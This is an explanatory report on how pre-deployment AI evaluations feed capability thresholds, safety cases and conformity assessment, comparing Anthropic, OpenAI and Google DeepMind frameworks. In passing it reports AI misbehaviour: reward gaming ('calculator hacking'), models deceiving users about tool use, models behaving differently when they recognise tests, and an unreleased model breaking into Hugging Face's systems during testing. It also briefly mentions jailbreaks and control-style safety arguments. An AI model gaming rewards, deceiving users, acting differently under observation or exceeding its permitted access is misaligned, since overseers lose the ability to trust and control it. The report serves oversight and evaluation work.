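# How pre-deployment evaluations are used in AI capability thresholds, safety cases and conformity assessment

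## What pre-deployment evaluations are and which decisions use them

A pre-deployment evaluation is a test of an AI model before it is released to users or widely used inside the company that built it. The developer, an outside firm or a government institute may run the test. Some tests are quick automated quizzes, and others are long trials with human volunteers. Most of the tests relevant to this report are of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day.

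Developers have tested their models for as long as they have sold them, but the results now have formal consequences. Depending on the results, a company may have to add protections before release. Results can also support one step in a written argument that a model is safe enough, or go into the file a manufacturer uses to show that a product meets the law. A test that works well for one of these purposes may be nearly useless for another, partly because the tests measure different things.

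### What the tests measure

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when someone tries hard to make it succeed. One of the abilities developers test for most often is helping with biological weapons. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, describes a direct test. Novices attempt a simulation of the main steps of an attack, some with access to the model and some without, and testers measure how much the model raises their success rate, which researchers call "uplift".

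Such trials are slow, so developers often begin with quicker tests. They may compare the new model's scores on standard biology questions with those of an older model that they already consider safe. If the new model scores consistently lower, they may not need to test further. Otherwise, they can test for a single skill that experts regard as a bottleneck, such as the ability to guide an amateur through laboratory work. These quicker tests require more assumptions. A bottleneck test, for example, relies on the experts having chosen the right bottleneck.

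A propensity evaluation measures what a model tends to do of its own accord, such as deceiving its user or exceeding its instructions. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe one they ran at OpenAI. They took real ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user's message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. A second AI model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including deceiving the user about the use of tools. The share of replies it flagged was their forecast of how often the new model would misbehave after release. A propensity evaluation has to measure frequency because one lie in a test is weak evidence of how often a model will lie to customers, whereas one success is enough to show that it can do something.

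A safeguard evaluation measures whether the protections around a model, such as refusals and filters, withstand misuse. OpenAI tests new models on its Challenging Prompts, real user messages that have already led to misbehaviour, to see whether the messages still produce forbidden content. In other tests, known as red-teaming, people invent new attacks. Protections have improved, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, users can still sometimes get harmful output by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps. A good result on these tests doesn't show what a model could do without its protections, since a model that refuses every question about pathogens may still be able to answer them.

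Capability tests depend heavily on elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's full ability through prompts, tools or further training, because a low score can mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to draw it out. Refusals make low scores even harder to interpret, so evaluators often test a version of the model with fewer protections. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* confirms that developers frequently give such versions to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body. Testers also have to decide whose effort to imitate. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Meta's commitment to prepare its test model with the tools that a particular attacker might use. That seems the right standard, though it will change after release because attackers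 will have better tools a year later. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found commitments on elicitation in only seven of the twelve company policies it compared in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

### What a result is for

The simplest formal use is to check whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability, set in advance, that triggers stronger safeguards or other action. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry. A model reaches it if it gives a person with basic technical training meaningfully more help in creating a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021 did. OpenAI may not deploy such a model until its safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk.

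In practice, doubt about whether a model is dangerous can be enough for developers to add safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that several developers added protections to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons. They did so without showing that the models had this ability, which would have required much stronger evidence.

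A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Suppose a developer wants to release a small model without special protections. The developer claims that the model cannot help an amateur build a biological weapon, and cites a trial in which amateurs with access to the model still failed at the laboratory work. The trial supports only part of the claim. A reader can accept its results and still reject the claim if they doubt that laboratory work is the real obstacle, or that the testers got as much out of the model as an attacker would.

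Conformity assessment is the procedure by which a manufacturer shows, before sale, that a product meets legal requirements. European makers of toys and lifts have long used it. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 extended it to AI products classed as high-risk, such as software for ranking job applicants. The provider of such software might measure its accuracy, record the results in a technical file and sign a declaration that the product complies. General-purpose models do not themselves go through this procedure, but the Act places separate duties on their developers.

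| | Who sets the bar | Who judges | What follows from failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | Usually the developer, in its own published policy | Usually the developer | Stronger safeguards, or no release |
| Safety case | The developer chooses the claim; whoever decides chooses how much proof to want | Whoever must accept the argument: company leaders, a reviewer or a regulator | The developer finds better evidence, adds safeguards or narrows the use |
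| Conformity assessment | Legislators, with technical detail from standards bodies | The provider or an independent body, subject to checks by authorities | The provider may not lawfully sell the product |

A high score counts as success in some evaluations and failure in others, which changes the developer's incentive to test thoroughly. The maker of recruitment software wants a high score for accuracy, so it has good reason to test the product at its best. A developer testing a model for weapons knowledge would usually prefer a low score, and weak efforts to elicit that knowledge tend to produce one. The same company often sets the threshold, runs the test and interprets the result, though none of this proves that anyone cheats.

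The boundary between company policy and law has also become less clear than the table suggests. California's Senate Bill 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework that includes their approach to thresholds. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models commit to defining measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. Both still leave much of the choice of thresholds to the company, so a developer with a loose threshold could comply fully with its own framework and take more risk than a stricter competitor.

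### How evaluations gained this weight

A frontier safety framework is a published policy that links evaluation results to safeguards and release decisions. METR proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first example that September. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) records that officials had encouraged leading developers to publish their safety policies before the AI Safety Summit of 1 and 2 November.

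At the next summit, in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024. This made what had been the practice of a few companies a shared commitment. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Zhipu.ai from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates.

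In the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024, archived by AGORA), the companies agreed to assess the risks of their frontier models before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training. They would set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and check how close their models were to those thresholds. They would not develop or deploy a model if no mitigation could keep the risk below the threshold. Each company would publish a framework by the following summit, in France in early 2025.

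These promises were voluntary and let companies set their own thresholds, with input from "trusted actors" such as their home governments. A company could base its thresholds on a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which the model is used. The main limit was that it should be possible to assess whether a model had breached a threshold. At the end of the summit, 27 nations agreed to work on shared thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

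The Seoul signatories have a mixed record of keeping their commitments. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers twelve policies, which by December 2025 included those of ten of the original sixteen signatories. It did not include policies from IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute or Zhipu.ai. Nine of the twelve policies contained capability thresholds, and nine set conditions for halting a deployment. The Seoul commitments did much to spread the framework format but were less successful at getting companies to include the same content.

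The EU's AI Act followed soon afterwards, entering into force in August 2024. Its duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply a year later. The United States started with testing agreements instead of a law. MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* dates the first of these, with Anthropic and OpenAI, to August 2024. The Trump administration later renegotiated them and, on 5 May 2026, announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST reported that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased.

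President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs agencies to build a classified process for measuring models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to be covered. Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, and the order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing. Officials finished the framework in August but did not publish it, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported.

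In September the heads of the leading AI companies signed an accord with Trump. It too was voluntary, and AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) lists internal and external safety audits among its main measures. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a White House body called the SI Force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. They also describe three federal proposals that would let a new regulator block dangerous models. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before each release of an advanced model, which they think would in effect formalise what the administration already does. If they are right, American practice has moved some way from the wording of the June order.

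### Testing before release, deciding about afterwards

All these decisions are difficult because they depend on how a model will behave after release, when millions of people use it under conditions of their own choosing, and tests only sample its behaviour beforehand, under conditions the testers choose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evaluation gap" to describe how results on pre-deployment tests do not reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk in the real world. Benchmark scores often seem to overstate how useful a system is in practice, while poor elicitation can make a dangerous ability look smaller than it is.

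After GPT-5.4 was released, Williams and colleagues checked the forecasts they had made using OpenAI's simulated deployment. They had predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies of "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training reward that first appeared in GPT-5.1. The actual rate was 35.2 per 100,000, about 21 times as high. Even at that rate, the behaviour appears only about once in 2,800 replies, so a test of 1,000 typical prompts would miss it about 70% of the time.

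That was their worst error for the model, and they traced it mainly to differences between the simulated environment and the live one. They estimate that a perfect simulation would have reduced their largest error to about 2.5-fold. For misbehaviours whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly forecast the direction of change in 92 per cent of the cases where they could compare it with the Challenging Prompts. The Challenging Prompts gave the correct direction in 54 per cent, little better than chance. Prompts chosen because they elicit misbehaviour are useful for finding weaknesses, but they are a poor guide to how often misbehaviour will occur. On average, however, the simulation was no more accurate than simply assuming that each misbehaviour would stay as common as it had been in the previous model.

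Realistic prompts also help because a model may recognise a test and behave differently in it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the model Beam remarks on being tested during safety evaluations and during ordinary use. A large difference would suggest that the tests look artificial. The report adds that the absence of such remarks proves little, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

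How much an error matters depends partly on whether the developer can correct it. A company that runs a model on its own computers can keep testing it after release, tighten the safeguards or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, can also keep testing it, but cannot recall the copies, and users can remove the safeguards more easily.

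## How test results decide whether a capability threshold has been crossed

A model meets OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology if it can give a novice meaningful help in making a known weapon. No test measures "meaningful help" directly, and nobody can stage an attack as an experiment, so someone has to decide what the available test scores imply about a real attack. Frontier safety frameworks describe how developers make that decision, which rests mostly on judgement even where the frameworks look precise.

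### From a threat model to a verdict

Deciding whether an AI model has crossed a capability threshold starts with a threat model, a description of who might use the model to cause harm and by what route. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only routes that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The harm must also be out of reach with older tools, such as those available in 2021, and OpenAI must be able to build a test that tracks the relevant ability. A threshold can therefore exist only for a danger that the developer has thought of and can measure. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework in April 2025 because it didn't meet these conditions. It also moved nuclear weapons to a list of topics for further research, partly because nobody can fully study their development outside a classified setting.

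The developer then defines a level of ability in words. The definition has to specify who receives the help, how much they get and what the comparison is, but it often leaves one of them unspecified. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI's biology threshold could mean enabling 0.01% of novices to make a weapon or all of them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is more exact about novel weapons. A model crosses that threshold if a team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities could use it in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there are perhaps a few hundred. The resulting weapon would have to be capable of harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse.

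Since nobody can test that directly, evaluators use proxy tasks. OpenAI's biology questions cover five stages, from the first idea for a weapon to its release, and include troubleshooting laboratory work. Other tests check whether the model can use relevant tools, for instance to order materials online. For each automated test, OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" beforehand, a score which suggests that the model may have reached the actual capability threshold.

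For these tests, OpenAI uses a version of the model that almost never refuses, at its highest settings and with the best available software for working in steps. If the company planned to publish the model's weights, it would also try further training. It still treats the result as a lower bound on what users may later get the model to do.

Tests need to give warning before a model reaches a dangerous level, because developers test only at intervals and safeguards take time to build. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, required this warning while models were still a sixfold scale-up short of that level. A year later the company admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish this buffer. It removed the number because its techniques could not give confident predictions, according to its history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026). Google DeepMind uses "alert thresholds",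 scores meant to flag a model that might reach a dangerous level before the next round of tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the alert threshold for cyberattacks in 2025, but the company judged that the model had not reached the dangerous level.

Experts then interpret the results. At OpenAI, staff compile them into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of company leaders. If the automated scores stay below their indicative thresholds, the panel may clear the model without further work. If they don't, it can declare the capability threshold crossed or order a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or testing by outside specialists. The panel may also consider how sound the tests were, so even a score well past the indicative threshold doesn't by itself establish that the model has crossed the capability threshold. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the panel's recommendation,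 and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

In October 2024, Anthropic stopped using prespecified tests and instead required staff to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from the threshold. Its reasons were that fixed tests may miss new risks, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance. Both reasons seem fair, but an outsider can check a score against a number published beforehand much more easily than they can check an argument written after the results came in.

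Whether a model has crossed the threshold determines its safeguards, so a mistake about its capabilities can lead to the wrong safeguards. In 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the model's hacking skills. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was not monitoring the model at the time. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

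### Three developers' thresholds

Anthropic's policy is at version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026. OpenAI's published framework dates from April 2025, and the company announced a rewrite in August 2026. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the rewrite was prompted by models approaching or reaching the highest thresholds in a document mostly written in 2023. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. The version discussed below is the third, from September 2025.

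| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Known weapons: significant help to people with, say, an undergraduate science degree. Novel weapons: the model replaces scarce specialists | High: meaningful help to novices with known threats. Critical: an expert can develop a highly dangerous new threat, or the model and its equipment do the whole job unaided | Help to actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm on a severe scale |
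| Cyberattacks | No threshold | High: automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the finding and exploiting of flaws. Critical: does so with unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or devises new kinds of attack from a bare goal | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Other thresholds | Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | AI self-improvement | Harmful manipulation; automated AI research; misalignment |
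| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice | A corporate governance body |
| What follows | For weapons, at least the safeguards already in place; for the rest, mainly monitoring, reporting and research projects | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too, and a halt until OpenAI has specified adequate ones | A safety case that the governance body must accept before general release |

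The largest difference is in the cyber row. The same hacking ability could halt development under OpenAI's text and cross no threshold under Anthropic's, so "below every threshold" means something different at each company. Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy kept cyber operations under active assessment, but Anthropic removed them in its February 2026 rewrite without giving a reason. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research institute GovAI, Williams and Freund guess that Anthropic now thinks such attacks are unlikely to end in catastrophe. Anthropic deals with other risks outside this policy, so the omission doesn't mean that it ignores hacking.

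Applying DeepMind's wording requires a forecast, because the "expected harm" a model adds depends on how many people would attempt an attack and how many would fail without the model's help, as well as on the model's skill. OpenAI's High level for biology is closer to what a tester can observe, although "meaningful" can be interpreted in many ways.

### Biological weapons: failing to rule a threshold out

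In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. These included tighter security against theft of the model and classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen questions and answers for material on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic applied the protections as a precaution because it could no longer show that Opus 4 was unable to significantly help a novice build such a weapon, though it had not established that the model could.

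Similarly, OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* warned that the company expected upcoming models to reach its High level. In July 2025 the company treated ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse and use software on a user's behalf, as High in biology, while stating that it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help novices.

Both decisions depend on the fact that low scores are more conclusive than high ones. A model that fails questions about basic virology almost certainly can't guide an amateur through making a virus, so a low score from a well-elicited model can rule out that it has crossed the threshold. A high score is much weaker evidence that it has, because a model may know the textbook and still be unable to help someone whose cell cultures keep dying. Quick tests can therefore clear weak models, but they provide little further information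 about models that score well.

Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" when it explained its 2026 rewrite. Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the passes did not make a strong argument that the risk was high either. It had supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but those results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

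If a developer adds safeguards only after someone has shown that a model is dangerous, a model in this ambiguous zone ships without them. The precautionary rule is to add safeguards unless someone has shown that the model is safe, even though they block some legitimate biologists' questions. That rule seems right for safeguards of this kind, because releasing a dangerous model without them could do serious harm. Anthropic found ASL-3 manageable, and its classifiers improved because the policy forced the company to build them.

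The rule is harder to follow when the required response is difficult to carry out. The most demanding security level in reports by the research organisation RAND is meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers, and RAND judged that compliance with it was "currently not possible". If a company must meet such a standard or stop work whenever it can't rule out a threshold, it has a strong reason to conclude that it can rule it out, especially when the evidence is weakest. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that confidently ruling out its threshold for automated AI research was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

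Ambiguous test results also undermined one of Anthropic's original hopes, that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to persuade governments and rival companies to act. Being unable to rule out that a model had crossed a threshold proved a weak argument for asking others to accept burdens.

### Cyberattacks: showing that a threshold is crossed

In early August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that this assessment was preliminary and that OpenAI was following the approach it had taken to biology in 2025. OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and continued testing. In less than a month, the assessment changed to "crossed".

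*Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) announced the decision on 1 September. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws in V8, a widely used JavaScript engine, that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two unreported flaws during the test. OpenAI then worked with experts to test Astra on a hardened browser and operating system. Astra built one attack that escaped the browser's protections when the browser opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary user account full control of the machine.

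Testing can show that a model has crossed a cyber threshold, because a tester can let the model attack a real browser on an isolated computer and see whether the attack works. No equivalent test is possible in biology, because nobody can ask a novice to make and release a pathogen. Interpreting the cyber results still takes some judgement. The Critical level refers to "many" hardened critical systems, while the tests OpenAI described covered a browser, its engine and an operating system. Extending those results to "many" systems requires an inference about how well the model's skill transfers, which is reasonable if the model finds new flaws by itself.

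The 2025 text calls for a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. The formal finding that Astra was Critical never had to stop the project outright, because OpenAI declared the safeguards sufficient for release in the same post. OpenAI did pause some training for two weeks, which it attributed to the Hugging Face breach, and it held back a larger run until 28 August. Smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls.

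The new safeguards were still substantial. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* set out stronger monitoring and security in August, and Constantin put the extra computing needed for the new monitoring at roughly 20%. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick its models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company also encrypted stored copies of the model and required it to pass alignment tests before staff could use it. Astra went on sale on 3 September. Such controls now begin well before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, treats research, internal use and public release as separate stages, each with its own protections.

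### Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026

Under its earlier policy, Anthropic promised that if a model reached a given level of ability, it would either have a given set of safeguards in place or pause. Anthropic dropped these conditional commitments for the higher levels in version 3.0, dated 24 February 2026. It argued that the total risk depends on every developer, and that if one stopped to build protections while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its influence and its ability to do safety research.

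For each threshold, the policy now lists the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of what its competitors do and the measures it thinks the whole industry should take. The two are close for known biological and chemical weapons. The industry standard calls for a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections and expects these to meet that standard.

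The gap between the industry standard and Anthropic's own plan begins with novel weapons. The standard calls for protections that would hold against even well-funded attackers, probably including security at RAND's fourth level, which is meant to withstand theft by states. Anthropic plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses and to advise policymakers on detecting such threats. It does not predict that this will meet the industry standard, so its promise is firmest where it has already built the safeguards.

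Two kinds of publication are supposed to make up some of the difference. Every three to six months Anthropic issues a risk report, which must state whether the company thinks it has crossed a threshold and whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals that the company will publicly grade itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company marked one goal complete in October 2026. The goal was to build, by January 2027, an internal method for getting past its weapons classifiers that would match everything found by participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find ways past them.

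Anthropic revised the policy four times between April and July 2026, and three of those revisions altered or clarified a threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has separate passages on the new definitions for novel weapons and for automated research. Some of the changes fixed ambiguities, but they also make it harder to compare findings from one report to the next.

#### The clauses that depend on competitors

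Anthropic has promised to delay development in two situations. If it had a clear lead over everyone else, it would delay until it could argue strongly that it had contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. If it had strong evidence that all its leading competitors could make such an argument, it would delay until its own protections were as good as theirs. If a competitor adopted a clearly better safeguard at a cost Anthropic could match, Anthropic would make a significant effort to catch up, but would not necessarily delay development.

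The promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research, so a model that crossed only a biological weapons threshold would not trigger them. They also don't cover a close race in which at least one rival is careless, the situation that worries Anthropic most, because one careless rival is enough to lift Anthropic's obligation to match the others. Anthropic says in the policy that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

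A competitor clause in OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to reduce its full set of safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI would have to confirm this rigorously, publicly acknowledge the change, judge that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk and remain more protective than the rival. Anthropic's old policy also started from a high standard that could be lowered, whereas its new policy starts from a lower standard that rises if other developers raise theirs.

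### Whether the rewrite weakened the commitment or made it honest

Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to see it more favourably, and they set out the case for each view. Because Anthropic had promised to pause, releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have done more damage to its reputation. An actual pause would also have been credible evidence that the company took the danger seriously, because of what it would have given up. A report in which the company calls the risk unacceptable but justifies release anyway will not have the same effect. Other companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's and may now loosen their promises without adding reports of their own.

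Williams and Freund most strongly criticize the policy for letting Anthropic set its own goals, judge its own progress and decide what to remove from the public version of its reports. The policy requires outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out so much that readers can't assess its conclusions. Williams and Freund think Anthropic could easily have promised more, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it releases models above a certain level.

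One argument that the change was honest is that a footnote in the old policy, by its second version, let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. The promised pause was always conditional, although many readers took it as binding and Anthropic did not correct them. If Anthropic had kept the promise and later used the clause, it would have had a strong incentive to argue that its model added little risk, whether or not that was true. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since a declaration could bring a pause. Williams and Freund add that Anthropic kept all its existing protections and that the new reports cover some models used only inside the company, which can be dangerous before public release.

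In October, thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduced a list of complaints by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, one of which was that the new policy abandons the unilateral commitment to slow or stop. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded to the list as a whole by citing sacrifices the company had made for safety, including very strict filtering of biology questions. These are good evidence that Anthropic will make sacrifices for safeguards, but weaker evidence about whether it would stop.

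How much the rewrite gave up depends mostly on whether Anthropic would ever have paused. Williams and Freund already thought a pause unlikely. If they were right, the rewrite removed a promise the company would have broken and gave readers a more accurate picture of what it would do. Astra gives some reason to rate such promises higher, since a developer did slow its most important project while a threshold was in doubt, but that slowdown lasted weeks and followed an embarrassing breach. The argument about incentives is more convincing. A company can be more candid about a finding that has milder consequences for it. But such a finding also protects the public less, and Anthropic has moved a long way from using the higher thresholds to trigger action towards using them to organise a report.

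Anthropic has since changed the checks that Williams and Freund criticised. In April it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to demand outside review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers. The board and the trust must both approve any decision to proceed that rests largely on the claim that competitors' models are just as risky. In July Anthropic narrowed another check by promising the complete report to at least 200 employees instead of to all staff with regular clearance.

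### How the frameworks score

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025) graded twelve companies' frameworks, before Anthropic rewrote its own, against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria cover identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the process. The companies scored between 8% and 35%. A company that matched the best of the twelve frameworks on every criterion would have scored 52%, so nearly half of the available marks were for things that no company had put in writing.

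Almost all the frameworks lacked a quantitative risk tolerance, meaning the highest probability of a given amount of harm that the company would accept. Most did not specify the level of ability at which development would pause, and few had a systematic way to look for risks that nobody had yet thought of. The scores rate the documents, and a company may behave better or worse than its document. The missing risk tolerance still matters for every threshold in this section, because a developer can find that a model gives novices "meaningful" help, or that its safeguards "sufficiently" reduce the risk, and outsiders have no figure they can use to dispute either finding.

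## How test results serve as evidence in a safety case

When a model crosses one of Google DeepMind's thresholds, the company's governance body must accept a safety case before general release. The threshold finding is yes or no, but the safety case has to explain why releasing the model is acceptable despite its having crossed the threshold. Test results support some steps of that explanation much better than others.

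### From nuclear reactors to AI models

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal safety case to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. Aviation, railways, carmaking, healthcare and high-rise building later adopted it. The regulator sets a goal, such as keeping the risk to passengers acceptably low, and leaves the operator to explain how its equipment meets that goal. The operator starts the case at the design stage and keeps revising it until the equipment goes out of service.

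Suppose a railway claims that its new train can always stop within a kilometre, and its evidence is a log of a hundred test stops. The argument connects the log to the claim. It might be that the test track was as slippery as any on the network, and that brakes in service will be no more worn than the ones in the test. An inspector can accept every number in the log and still reject the claim because the test brakes were new. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the argument as the bridge between evidence and claim. In a large case, the main claim splits into sub-claims, each with its own argument and evidence, and engineers often draw the result as a tree.

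An AI safety case relies on tests far more heavily than a railway safety case does. Much of the evidence that a train is safe comes from its design, because engineers chose the brakes, know how the parts work and can calculate what happens if one fails. AI developers train a model on a simple objective, such as predicting the next word, and then test it to find out what it can do.

### Which argument needs which test

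Much of the work on safety cases for frontier AI builds on *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024), which sorts the possible arguments into four categories: inability, control, trustworthiness and deference.

An inability argument is that the model could not cause the harm even if someone tried to make it do so. Supporting this argument requires capability evaluations with strong elicitation. A control argument is that the measures around the model would prevent the harm even if the model is capable of causing it. Supporting this one requires safeguard evaluations, in which testers attack those measures or use a model to attack them.

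A trustworthiness argument holds that the model would not cause the harm even if it had the chance. Propensity evaluations are the natural evidence for this, but the developer also has to show that good behaviour in tests carries over to situations where bad behaviour would achieve more. In a deference argument, the developer relies on other AI systems' judgement that the model is safe, and must show that those systems are competent and honest.

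The same test result can support one safety argument while ruling out another. If a model completes a long hacking exercise without exceeding its instructions, that is some evidence that it is trustworthy, but the developer can no longer argue that it is unable to hack. Clymer and colleagues expected developers to rely less on inability arguments as models improved, and Anthropic and OpenAI have already had to do so in biology.

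Other arguments span these families. Lee and colleagues note that Buhl and colleagues, in their work on frontier safety cases, describe arguments that estimate the risk directly. Developers can also argue that a new system is no riskier than what people already use. This comparison has a weak baseline, because the people or software used for comparison have often never passed a formal safety assessment.

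### A cyber inability argument, step by step

Goemans and colleagues (2024) published a template for arguing that a model lacks dangerous hacking ability. The template starts from a claim about the whole system, breaks that claim into threat models, derives proxy tasks from them, and specifies how to run the tests. The company and model in the example below are invented.

The company's top claim is that selling online access to its model, without special cyber protections, would not create an unacceptable risk of serious cyberattacks. The claim should specify how the model is released. If the company later published the model's weights, outsiders could train it further on hacking, and the case would no longer apply. The company also has to define "unacceptable" by setting a risk tolerance.

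**Threat models.** Next, the company lists who might attack whom, and how the model would help. A novice might use it to attack a small business with known techniques. A skilled criminal group might use it to find new software flaws faster, or the model might carry out a whole intrusion on its own. The company has to defend a sub-claim for each of these routes, plus the claim that no other route matters. Testing can't establish that last claim, which rests on expert opinion and the history of past attacks.

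**Proxy tasks.** For the criminal group, the company might test the model on known flaws in older software. If the model can't find them, the company can argue that it lacks the dangerous ability to find new flaws in well-defended software, because a model with that ability would also be able to find these easier ones.

Failure on a proxy task is good evidence of failure at the real job only if the proxy is easier than the real job, or is a part of the job that attackers can't avoid. If the test allows one hour and bans internet searches, a failure is weak evidence that criminals with a month and a browser would also fail. Feakins and colleagues found that the published template omits this kind of reasoning in one place, where it puts evidence directly beneath the claim that the system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack.

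The company must decide whether to test the model alone or with a person. Automated runs are cheap and easy to repeat, but a model that always gets stuck on one step may still be very useful to a criminal who can do that step. Testing the novice route requires an uplift trial with people.

**Elicitation.** The scores have to be close to the best an attacker could get. This premise can be false from the start if the testers were less inventive than real attackers, or become false months later when someone publishes better tools. A careful company would therefore set a date to repeat the tests.

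Finally, the company compares the scores with the level it chose in advance. It needs enough tasks to rule out luck, and some reason to believe that the scores reflect the model's full ability.

Slight doubts about each premise of a safety case can add up to considerable doubt about the whole case. If the list of threat models, the proxy tasks, the setting, the elicitation and the results each have an independent 95% chance of being sound, the chance that all five are sound is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. The remaining 23% is the probability that the case gives less support than it appears to. This differs from the probability that the model is dangerous, because a harmless model can have a faulty safety case.

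Developers can no longer use this template for the most capable models. For OpenAI's Astra, for example, the argument would fail at the proxy tasks. The template still suits smaller models, and reviewers can use it as a list of points to challenge in any inability argument.

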